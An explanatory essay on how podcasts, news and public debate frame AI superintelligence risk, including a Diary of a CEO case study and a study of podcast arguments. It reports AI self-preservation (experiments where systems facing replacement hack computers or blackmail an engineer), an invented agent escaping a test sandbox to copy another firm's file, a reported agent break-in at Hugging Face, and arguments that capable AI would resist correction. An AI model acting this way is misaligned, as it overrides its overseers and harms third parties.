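# How podcasts, news and public debate frame AI superintelligence, and what the public believes about the risk

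## What is superintelligence, and what does it mean to frame it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. For a long time the idea interested mainly science-fiction writers and a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists. Podcast hosts, reporters, politicians and the heads of AI companies now discuss it with mass audiences. Their descriptions of it range from a cause of human extinction to a marketing trick.

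Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition leaves out tasks nobody pays for and requires AI to do better than humans, not just match them. Two people may therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agree about what today's systems can do.

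An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. Under this definition, a catastrophe would include a world in which people lived comfortably but could never again decide anything important.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI. It reached newspapers in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited scientists in the field, began to warn the public. Estimates range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), but they often aren't comparable. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making AI systems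 do what people intend), wrote in April 2023 that he saw roughly a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. The Independent put the 50% in its headline. Hinton also gives two numbers, above 50% based on his own impression and 10–20% after taking other people's views into account.

People who expect a loss of control argue that engineers train a modern AI system rather than write its behaviour line by line, and cannot yet tell from the result what it will aim at in a new situation. Whatever the aim, more resources would help the system achieve it and a shutdown would get in the way, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong aim would have a reason to resist correction. If it also plans better than the people in charge of it, they may not get another chance to correct it. Sceptics mainly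 reply that intelligence alone does not give a system power. It acts through the access that people give it, and they grant that access in stages, so they can find and fix faults at each one. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) also reports Johnson and Verdicchio's view that debates about AI risk can mistake machine autonomy for the human autonomy that drives technological harm. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would notice a dangerous fault while they could still act on it.

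### What framing is

The study of framing comes partly from sociology. In *Frame Analysis*, Goffman (1974) argued that people make sense of what is going on around them by bringing frames to it. A "primary framework" gives meaning to a scene that would otherwise have none. People can also transform a scene that already has a meaning. One way is keying, which gives the activity a new sense, as when actors rehearse a murder. Another is fabrication, in which someone arranges the scene to give others a false idea of it. In Goffman's terms, a company that sets an AI system to hack a practice network is keying an attack. If the system then breaks into a real server, onlookers have to decide whether they are still watching an exercise.

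In *Framing*, Entman (1993) turned the idea into a tool for reading texts. To frame, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular understanding of the matter. A speaker can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and propose a remedy. Entman's example was the cold-war frame in American foreign news. Reporters identified civil wars abroad as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. One sentence can perform several of these functions. A text may also lack some of them, and plenty of talk about superintelligence describes a vivid problem but proposes no remedy.

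What a speaker leaves out can matter as much as what they say. Entman argued that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered only two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either war now or sanctions now with war likely later. Political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation, so reporters did not treat it as news and the public never pressed for it. A journalist could have balanced the two camps carefully and still left readers with a narrow choice. Entman therefore distinguished between scattering a few opposing facts through a story and challenging its dominant frame. A two-hour interview about extinction that includes one sceptical question does not challenge the dominant frame.

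Calling a message "framed" is not a criticism. In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing as a natural and unavoidable part of communication, and its effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. A speaker with limited time has to choose where to start. Audiences also do not simply absorb the frames they encounter. Entman located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, and warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

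### Framing, agenda-setting and new facts

Two other kinds of media effect are easy to confuse with framing. One is agenda-setting, which is influence over which issues people consider important. McCombs and Shaw first tested this in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, during the American presidential campaign of 1968. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political coverage of nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters that served the town. The emphasis on the main issues in major news items correlated almost perfectly with the voters' emphasis, at 0.967. Their hypothesis came from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but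 is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

This striking number is weaker evidence than it looks. The study compared one town as a group with its media as a group, on a handful of issues, and McCombs and Shaw said plainly that such correlations do not prove that the media set the agenda. Editors might follow their readers, though McCombs and Shaw thought this less likely because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill. Events might also influence both. A war, for example, can get onto front pages and into people's minds without either causing the other. The same doubt applies to any chart in which coverage of AI and worry about AI rise together.

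*Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) distinguishes agenda-setting, which concerns whether people think about an issue, from framing, which concerns how they think about it. Agenda-setting is thought to work through heavy coverage, which makes an issue easier to recall. Framing is thought to work by suggesting that another idea applies to the issue, as when a news story invites readers to judge tax policy by its effect on unemployment. The audience must already have that idea in memory or get it from the story. Someone who grew up on films about rebellious machines probably needs little help to connect "AI" with "takeover", but the thought that a company might profit from frightening its own customers takes more explaining.

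Scheufele and Tewksbury also suspected that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing needs attention, but they had only mixed evidence for this. If they were right, a headline that people scroll past could add superintelligence to their worries without giving them any particular view of it. A long podcast would get more of the attention that framing needs.

Framing also differs from persuasion by new facts. A listener who hears for the first time that a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% learns something, and may change her mind because of it. A host who calls it "one chance in twenty of catastrophe" and another who calls it "nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding one" convey the same fact in two frames. Such rewording can have large effects. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Entman retells, participants chose between programmes against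 a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when the researchers described it as letting 400 people die.

Scholars call this equivalence framing, because the two versions are logically the same. Cacciatore contrasts it with emphasis framing, in which the communicator changes the content of the message. Almost all framing of superintelligence is emphasis framing, which is hard to separate from ordinary persuasion. Scheufele and Tewksbury objected that a study comparing a message about financial risk with one about social consequences measures the effect of different content, and that if this counts as framing, so does most persuasion. The objection seems fair for media research on AI too. Participants who read about extinction receive different facts from those who read about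 biased hiring software, so an experimenter who finds a difference between them cannot attribute all of it to the frame. Emphasis framing is still the right name for how a host or an editor chooses among true facts, but it doesn't isolate a psychological mechanism.

### One event under five frames

During unsettled times, such as when a new technology arrives, people with different interests push rival frames. Sociologists call this a framing contest. Anthis and colleagues studied the framing contest over AI using several hundred thousand newspaper articles, over a million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They also cite Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that faster AI development is good), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. For superintelligence, a slightly different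 set of five is more useful because rivalry and commercial motive should be separate categories.

An invented event shows how they differ. A company tests an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, on a set of hacking puzzles. The test environment should have no route to the internet, but an engineer has left one connection open. The agent finds it, reaches another firm's server and copies a file that helps with the puzzles. Staff notice the next morning and cut the connection. (OpenAI's agents did something of this sort on a far larger scale in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.)

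Under the loss-of-control frame, AI may escape human control and destroy or disempower humanity. A writer who holds this view starts with the fact that nobody told the agent to leave. The writer blames training that rewards success without reliably teaching limits, and sees the open connection as only the route the agent happened to use. The writer argues that a more capable agent would do worse things and hide them better, so the company is reckless to build one, and governments should stop it until researchers can show that they know how to keep control.

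In the present-harms frame, the harms that matter are those AI does now, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The story starts with the firm whose server the agent entered. In this telling, managers ran a hazardous test and left others to bear the harm, and talk of a rogue machine excuses them. The remedy is for courts and regulators to hold the company liable and enforce existing laws. People who use this frame often rely on what Anthis and colleagues call a master frame, a general moral idea such as fairness or justice that people carry over from other disputes.

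People who use the race frame think the main danger is that a rival country or company will build superintelligence first. They see the incident as a preview of what a rival's agent could do to hospitals or power stations, and its cause hardly matters to them. They think a pause would be irresponsible and want tighter security and faster work. A critic who blames competition for making the company careless, and who wants a treaty, may also use the word "race" but is not using this frame, because that critic sees the race as the cause and loss of control as the problem.

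The hype frame focuses on the announcement. People who use it argue that talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, mainly serves those who sell AI. They would say that a program used a connection somebody forgot to close, and that the company called it an escape because a dangerous product sounds powerful. They would want reporters to ask for the logs and investors to wait for an independent test.

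In the last frame, AI is a normal technology that will spread gradually and that people can govern as they have governed earlier ones. A writer using this frame would point to a badly configured network and a missing alarm. They would divide the blame as people do after an industrial accident, and propose routine, specific remedies such as incident reports, inspections, restricted permissions and a second person to check the settings.

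None of these five writers has to state anything false. They agree that the connection was open but disagree about whether it caused the incident or only made it possible. Writers also take a side through their choice of verb. "The agent escaped" suggests that the software had something like an intention, whereas "the company's software entered a server without permission" keeps people responsible. Anthis and colleagues found that one of the main debates over AI is where it falls between a passive tool and a humanlike "digital mind". They list deciding who is responsible among the hard problems that push people towards one frame or another.

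Evidence can still inform the choice. If engineers close the connection and repeat the test, and the agent looks for another way out, one engineer's carelessness becomes a much weaker explanation. If the behaviour disappears, the case for a deeper fault in training weakens. The remedies are harder to reconcile than the diagnoses. Someone can support both compensation for the injured firm and better alarms, but halting development is incompatible with speeding it up.

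### How the subject reached the public

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the loss-of-control argument to readers outside the field. In January 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. The letter was mild and asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Some signatories thought the press already paid too much attention to the dangers.

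In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, the same institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems. Within days, critics accused the signatories of distracting the public from known harms or advertising their products.

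In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its conclusion. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In a little over ten years, the calls had gone from more research to a pause and then to a ban.

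In 2026 the warnings were accompanied by incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and came from people who still worked at the companies or had just left. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all humans, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. By the end of that month the White House was also using the term "super intelligence". Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, noted that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses another usually risks losing credibility with the audience or not being understood. Sceptics who consider superintelligence a confused idea now have to use the word to argue against it.

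## How do popular podcasts present superintelligence?

The longest popular accounts of superintelligence are podcast interviews. Many of the best-known ones come from The Diary of a CEO, a show hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett that also covers health, politics and war. The main examples here are four of its interviews on AI: Tristan Harris in *AI Expert* (2025), Stuart Russell in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Yoshua Bengio in *Creator of AI* (2025) and Daniel Kokotajlo in *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). A fifth guest, the technology critic Ed Zitron, took the opposite side in *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026).

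The show makes all of these episodes in much the same way. The producers choose a guest, write a title and design a thumbnail (the small picture people see before they click). They publish a conversation of about two hours, and short clips circulate on social media. Far more people see the title or a clip than hear the whole conversation, so it matters what the title and clips leave out.

### What the audience figures count

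Steven Bartlett's The Diary of a CEO had 19.5 million YouTube subscribers in September 2026 and The Joe Rogan Experience had 21.1 million, according to the Irish Times profile *Podcaster Steven Bartlett* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported in *Steven Bartlett* (2026) that Bartlett's show had passed 20 million by November. Many subscribers may have come for other topics, such as sleep, and never opened an episode about AI.

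The Irish Times also reports that the show's listens and views together regularly exceed 100 million a month. That figure counts plays rather than people, so someone who plays five episodes adds five to the total, and someone who stops after a few minutes may count as much as someone who stays for two hours. It also includes episodes on every subject, not just AI. Zitron's own podcast, Better Offline, has over a million downloads a month, according to The Diary of a CEO's notes. Downloads aren't directly comparable with plays, because an episode can be downloaded and never played, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Zitron reached many new people by appearing on Bartlett's show.

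Surveys instead estimate how many people a host reaches. In early 2025, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford asked Americans which commentators they had come across in the past week, and 22% said they had seen or heard Rogan discussing the news. Respondents may misremember, and the question was not about AI. None of the figures here measures how many people have heard a full argument about superintelligence.

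### The guest and the title

Most AI guests on The Diary of a CEO have biographies that suggest inside knowledge, and some clearly do have it. Bengio is the most-cited scientist on Google Scholar, and Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Kokotajlo worked on forecasting at OpenAI and, when he left, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

The producers use similar labels for guests who fit them less well. Harris, their "AI Expert", was a design ethicist at Google and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit. He is known for criticizing social media and does not build or test AI systems. Karen Hao, the guest in *AI Whistleblower* (2026), is a journalist, and the people who took a risk were the 90 OpenAI employees who talked to her. Mo Gawdat, the guest in *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), used to be chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory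 for speculative projects. The producers call Bengio the "Creator of AI", although researchers were already working under the name "artificial intelligence" in 1956, eight years before he was born.

| Guest and date | Label in the title | Credentials | Claim in the title | Frame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tristan Harris, 27 November 2025 | AI Expert | Former Google design ethicist; co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology | "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! We Need To Start Protesting!" | Loss of control, along with lost jobs; blames the race between companies | Protest; vote only for politicians who care about AI |
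| Stuart Russell, 4 December 2025 | The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI | Computer science professor at Berkeley; directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI | "2030 Might Be The Point Of No Return! We've Been Lied To About AI!" | Loss of control | A design for safe AI that he has worked on for a decade |
| Yoshua Bengio, 18 December 2025 | Creator of AI | Computer science professor in Montréal; Turing Award winner | "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! These Jobs Won't Exist in 24 Months!" | Loss of control, along with weapons, cybercrime and lost jobs | AI built not to harm people, the aim of his non-profit, LawZero |
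| Daniel Kokotajlo, 13 July 2026 | OpenAI Whistleblower | Former OpenAI researcher; founder of the AI Futures Project | "AI Has A 70% Chance Of Going Horribly Wrong!" | Loss of control, along with lost jobs | "Plan A", an American–Chinese agreement to delay superintelligence |
| Ed Zitron, 27 August 2026 | The Man Who Calls BS On AI | Technology critic, podcaster and head of a PR firm | "AI Is The World's Greatest SCAM, And They All Know It!" | Hype | None in the show's notes, apart from a late chapter on what the public should do |

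The Harris and Bengio episodes, released three weeks apart, share a sentence in their titles. The rest of Bengio's title, about jobs that won't exist in 24 months, nearly repeats the title of *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* (2025), a May episode with three quite different guests. Read literally, the May title means those jobs will be gone by May 2027, and Bengio's December title means they will be gone by December 2027. The phrase seems more likely to come from the show than from a view all five guests shared about the next two years, so a viewer shouldn't treat it as any guest's forecast.

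The show also uses urgent titles for subjects other than AI. In November 2026, its newest episodes included one with a neurologist on alcohol ("Watch This Now!") and one with a political scientist on the war with Iran, with the prediction in its title that 2027 "Will Be Devastating" if the escalation continued. Thumbnails can be even blunter, and people who scroll past one read its claim without hearing the conversation. *How Steven Bartlett Fooled The World*, a hostile essay on the site RecentlyHeard, describes the thumbnail for a June 2026 interview with Vice President JD Vance, which read "The Iran War Is Over" while the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz continued.

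Of the five titles, only Harris's contains a remedy. The others contain only a danger or a fraud, although the guests do have proposals. Russell's, for example, is too detailed to fit in a title. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), a February interview in the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, he discussed an open letter, apparently the superintelligence statement of October 2025. He said it was meant only to set conditions for going ahead, not to demand a ban. Companies would have to prove safety first, and he admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

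### Two hours with one guest

Bartlett has a good defence of the long interview. He told the Los Angeles Times about a young offender who couldn't follow an episode because "you guys used big words". Since then, Bartlett has seen himself as a bridge to the listener who knows least about the subject, and he says he has to fight his urge to look intelligent. Few researchers write for that listener. The format also gives researchers time to go through objections, while a newspaper story rarely has space for even one. In about two hours, Russell could explain his "gorilla problem" (gorillas have little say over their future because a more intelligent species exists) and then answer the obvious objections. The episode has chapters on why people couldn't just pull the plug and on whether China would win if America stopped.

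These podcasts usually have no second guest who knows the subject and disagrees. Bartlett raises objections as an interested layman, but the expert gets the last word. One example is his interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, which Dir.bg published in Bulgarian as *До 2030 г. ще останат само 5 професии*. Bartlett suggests that things will be fine because AI companies are run by very clever people with a moral and legal duty not to cause harm. Yampolskiy answers that their only obligation is to make money for investors.

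A corporate lawyer, as a second guest, would have objected that companies can be liable for the harm they cause, and that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a public purpose against profit. Yampolskiy might have replied that such duties are weak in practice, and he might have been right. That argument would have been more useful than the one listeners heard, but a host without legal training could hardly have provided it.

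Bartlett also interrupts very little. He told The Irish Times that he once let Adam Neumann, the co-founder of WeWork, talk for stretches of 15 minutes, and said, "That's my style of interviewing." This style suits a story about childhood trauma better than an argument with several steps, because a listener who doubts the second step has to hear the rest without an answer.

The chapter headings in the show's notes give a rough idea of how much he questions each guest. Leaving out introductions and adverts, 6 of the 30 headings for Harris end in a question mark, compared with 21 of 42 for Russell, 11 of 29 for Kokotajlo and 30 of 38 for Zitron. The producers write these headings, so the count partly measures their style, and a question can be friendly. But the wording also suggests that he challenges Zitron more than Harris. Harris's chapters include the statement "AI Will Do Anything for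 Its Own Survival". Zitron's include "What Would It Take For You To Change Your Mind About AI?" and "Could Your Narrative Be Helping AI Companies?", and one chapter is devoted to rebuttals from technology executives.

The RecentlyHeard essay's charge of "credulous curiosity" is too simple, since Bartlett evidently can press a guest, but he seems to have pressed Zitron, the sceptic, hardest. One innocent explanation is that Zitron came last, after Bartlett had spent months hearing objections from other guests. Still, a listener who heard both episodes would have heard scepticism treated as a position that needs defending and much of the case for alarm presented as information.

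Over a longer period, the show does offer a variety of views. In *Scott Galloway* (2026), Galloway, a marketing professor, dismisses the AI "job apocalypse" as marketing hype. Hao argues that talk of an American–Chinese arms race may be misleading and politically driven. Gawdat considers the people in charge of AI more dangerous than the technology. The mathematician John Lennox framed the subject in religious terms, as Christian Today reported in *Diary of a CEO's Steven Bartlett and John Lennox discuss AI*. He described the wish to enhance humanity beyond its limits as an old human drive towards "self-deification", and feared that people would start to treat unconscious machines as conscious.

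The normal-technology frame is hard to find among these episodes, and guests almost never appear together. Kokotajlo gave his odds of catastrophe in July, and six weeks later Zitron argued that superintelligence was a myth sold by billionaires. Neither had to answer the other. Entman distinguishes scattering opposing facts from challenging a dominant frame, and the same distinction applies here to whole episodes. A subscriber may hear every side without ever hearing someone competent test one side's best argument.

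### What happened to Kokotajlo's 70%

The page for the Kokotajlo episode uses the same 70% figure for different claims. The title gives AI a 70% chance of "going horribly wrong". The notes open with a stronger claim, a 70% chance that AI leads to human extinction. A few lines later, the producers write that Kokotajlo puts the odds of "catastrophe" as high as 70%.

Kokotajlo apparently made the weaker claim. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, reports from a public transcript that Kokotajlo meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and that he corrected himself during the interview to say that extinction was only one possible result. Hamamoto's article is second-hand evidence, written with the help of AI and published on the site of a company that sells AI services. But it agrees with the producers' own second version and with a June 2024 New York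 Times report, which gave 70% as Kokotajlo's probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

Kokotajlo's 70% chance of AI takeover could mean a much lower chance of extinction. If half of all takeovers ended in extinction (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of extinction would be 35%. Anyone who repeats "70% chance of extinction" is therefore attributing to him a forecast he took care not to make. His forecast is still not optimistic, because takeover would count as an existential catastrophe even without extinction. The Independent's 2023 headline about Paul Christiano's 50% could have misled readers in a similar way.

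Kokotajlo's other qualifications also got little space. The chapter on the odds of extinction takes up less than seven minutes of the two-hour episode. By Hamamoto's account, his median date for superintelligence was 2029, but he said it could take about ten years. The notes include only the early end, "before the end of the decade". He also discussed a danger that would remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. A company could own a vast number of copies of one model, which he compared to an army, and the few people who commanded it could end up running everything. A listener who rejects the loss-of-control argument could still share this worry about power.

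The notes also advertise "the one plan he thinks could still save us all", which is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario his organisation published four days before the episode. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree by 2029 on ways to monitor each other's AI development. They delay superintelligence until 2040, spread the technology across companies and countries, and build computing centres that they can shut down. Kokotajlo recommends the plan, but he told Bartlett he did not expect it to happen, according to Hamamoto. The notes also say he "walked away from $2 million". He did put his shares at risk by refusing to sign, but in May 2024, after press reports about the case, OpenAI said it would not take vested shares back from departing staff.

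Podcast interviews also circulate as short clips and news headlines. In the summer of 2026, a clip of Bartlett complaining that two or three glasses of wine could ruin his next few days drew mockery that a two-hour recording probably never would have. Dir.bg's headline about Yampolskiy's appearance focused on five surviving professions and 99% unemployment by 2030. In the article itself, he answers Bartlett's question about the probability of catastrophe by saying that nobody can know for sure. After Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) put "No one knows what happens next" in its headline. A reader of either headline gets the most quotable moment of a long conversation and may never learn what else was said.

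### Who checks the claims?

Bartlett says he is not a journalist. "I have conversations with people," he told the Los Angeles Times. But his show does check some of its guests' claims. It has employed a full-time fact-checker with a doctorate for about a year and a half, and it adds notes and pop-ups on screen to correct or clarify what guests say. Bartlett told The Irish Times that he was also working with an AI company to analyse transcripts for accuracy.

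The show's fact-checker is a medical one, which makes sense because a BBC investigation in December 2024 accused the show of amplifying health misinformation, and bad advice about cancer can kill a listener within months. The notes for a November 2026 interview about dementia link to a document of "Independent Research", but the notes for the Harris and Russell interviews have no such link. The notes for Kokotajlo's interview include a reading list on AI risk from the blog of Redwood Research, an organisation that works on that risk, and the other links about AI lead to his own two scenarios. These links are useful to a curious listener, but they don't provide a fact-check of his claims.

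AI episodes are also harder to check, because no database can settle whether superintelligence will arrive by 2029. A checker could still show how much forecasters disagree and tell listeners when a guest's view is unusual. Claims about current systems are easier to check. According to its notes, Russell's episode will explain "why current AI systems already lie and self-preserve". That claim rests on experiments in which researchers gave the systems specific instructions, and a line on screen describing the experiments would help viewers understand it.

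### How other programmes do it

Joe Rogan also talks to one guest for two or three hours, usually without an opponent, but his titles give only a number and a name, such as "#2345 – Roman Yampolskiy", with no warning about what will happen by 2030. He has also interviewed people from the industry at length. His guests have included the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2019, Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen in 2023, Yampolskiy in July 2025 and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, in December 2025. As on Bartlett's show, they appear separately and so don't argue with one another. When Rogan said that many heads of AI companies expect the technology to be good for humanity, Yampolskiy answered that these same people give a 20–30% chance that it kills everyone. Some of them have said similar things, but others haven't, and none of them was there to respond.

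*The Last Invention*, a series that the audio company Longview launched in October 2025, uses a narrated script to connect excerpts from its reporters' many interviews. Its title comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Unlike a single interview, this format lets an editor put a claim next to a rival's answer even if the two never met, and lets a narrator stop to explain a term or give some history. But the listener depends on the narrator to choose the rivals. The series opens with a tip about a conspiracy in Silicon Valley, then turns to the people who want to speed up AGI, stop it or prepare for it. All three groups expect AGI to come, which leaves no obvious place for someone who thinks the whole idea is confused.

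Sceptics have their own shows. In *AI Reality Check*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues for a calmer reading of alarming or excited AI news. In March 2026 the comedian Adam Conover interviewed Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who developed the normal-technology argument at Princeton. These shows present a sceptical view that is scarce on *The Diary of a CEO*, but they seldom include anyone who opposes it. Conover, for example, was already a critic of the AI companies, so his listeners did not hear Narayanan questioned by someone who expects superintelligence soon.

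On Doom Debates, the host, Liron Shapira, argues with his guests. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, he debates Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s. Kaplan puts his P(doom) at 10% and thinks that a network of AI systems that check one another's work could bring it below 0.01%. Shapira disagrees, and they argue over whether intelligence makes an AI more thoughtful, and whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive next to a "Caesar" that wanted to conquer the universe. Kaplan's plan depends on the answers to questions like these. At the end, Shapira sums up and Kaplan gets a closing statement. They agreed on little, but Kaplan called it one of his best podcast appearances because of the pushback. The format's weakness is that Shapira moderates the debate while also taking a side. He thinks doom is likely, and Kaplan also takes the risk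 of extinction seriously, so they mostly debate how to reduce it.

Having several guests on a podcast does not guarantee a real debate. In May 2025, The Diary of a CEO held an "emergency debate" with Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein and the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley. None of them was an AI safety researcher. The episode notes described the topic as "the terrifying warning signs", which presented the signs as terrifying before listeners had heard the debate.

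Two specialist or institutional programmes help to separate the effect of the packaging from what the guests bring. Two weeks after his episode with Bartlett came out, Kokotajlo recorded an interview over two days for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published it with a transcript and a written summary, and they make clear near the start of the summary that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. With the transcript, a reader can check any sentence in minutes. The programme aims to help the world get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI, so its host is not a hostile examiner either.

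Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, presented Bengio more soberly, without the exclamation marks. The episode opens with him saying that AI systems have goals "that we did not put in" and that, in experiments, systems facing replacement might hack other computers or blackmail an engineer. Bartlett's producers therefore did not invent the alarm, but their title added the two-year deadline and the vanishing jobs and left out the experiments.

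### How typical are these shows?

People remember an episode partly because it alarmed them, so a list of famous AI episodes will probably make podcasts look more frightening than they are. A fair count would draw episodes at random from the charts and have several people independently record the guest, the frame the episode used and whether anyone objected. An analysis of Lex Fridman's guests is a step in that direction, but it covers only one show.

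Even The Diary of a CEO covers superintelligence only occasionally. None of its five newest episodes in mid-November 2026 was mainly about it. Two were about war and world politics, one was about dementia, and one was about the comedian Katt Williams's life. The fifth was an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, who spent about 13 minutes on AI, including self-driving cars, 30% unemployment and whether billionaires should write the rules.

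## What do optimists and pessimists on podcasts disagree about?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show whose conversations usually last two to three hours, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mainly about how AI will develop and what will cause what. The two sides disagree less often about present facts or about what is good and bad.

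"Optimist" and "pessimist" are loose terms here because Koçak and colleagues labelled conclusions rather than people. The roboticist Sergey Levine, for example, argued that today's risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from overly capable systems. That conclusion counts as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

### From conversation to argument

The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's remarks. They then used each summary to list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them.

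An invented example shows the five kinds of premise. A podcast guest says that AI companies are racing one another (a current fact), that racing makes them skip safety tests (a cause) and that the next models will be able to run a cyberattack on their own (a forecast). By "safety test" she means a test run by an outside body (a definition). She also assumes, without saying so, that such a cyberattack would be bad (a value). She concludes that governments should slow the companies down.

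The models join the premises into a chain. Some premises support a conclusion only in combination, some imply others, and value premises connect a prediction to a judgment about whether the outcome is desirable. If a step is missing, the models supply it, because Koçak and colleagues assume that the guest meant to be coherent. Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 76.0% rest on at least one premise that the guest never stated. Guests left only about 5% of their forecasts unstated, but about 42% of their value premises and 40% of their definitions, so listeners often have to infer a guest's values and definitions.

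Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and wrote the final version. To check the results, two doctoral students extracted the arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. In the first round, in November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and both found arguments that the models had missed. After the researchers revised the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 chains and found nothing made up.

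### Where the arguments part

Existential risk came up in 209 of the conclusions, about one in nine. Of these, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, left out pairs from the same speaker, and used the models to judge whether one person could hold both. The models judged 82.0% of the 9,182 pairs incompatible. In the debates about jobs and about human relationships, they judged most optimistic-pessimistic pairs compatible.

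For each contradictory pair, the models then looked for premises that could not both be true, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root one. For example, if two people argue about whether a dam needs a second spillway only because they disagree about how much rain will fall, the disagreement about rainfall is the root.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
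|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic / pessimistic / neutral conclusions | 87 / 106 / 16 | 66 / 36 / 18 | 36 / 29 / 33 |
| Opposed pairs that contradict each other | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots about causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Roots about forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Roots about current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Roots about values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Roots about definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

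Current facts make up 38.6% of the premises in the existential-risk arguments but only 19.0% of the roots, while forecasts make up 10.7% of the premises and 25.7% of the roots. Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so the thousands of pairs are not independent disagreements. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly redrawing the conclusions at random and recalculating, and both gaps remained clear.

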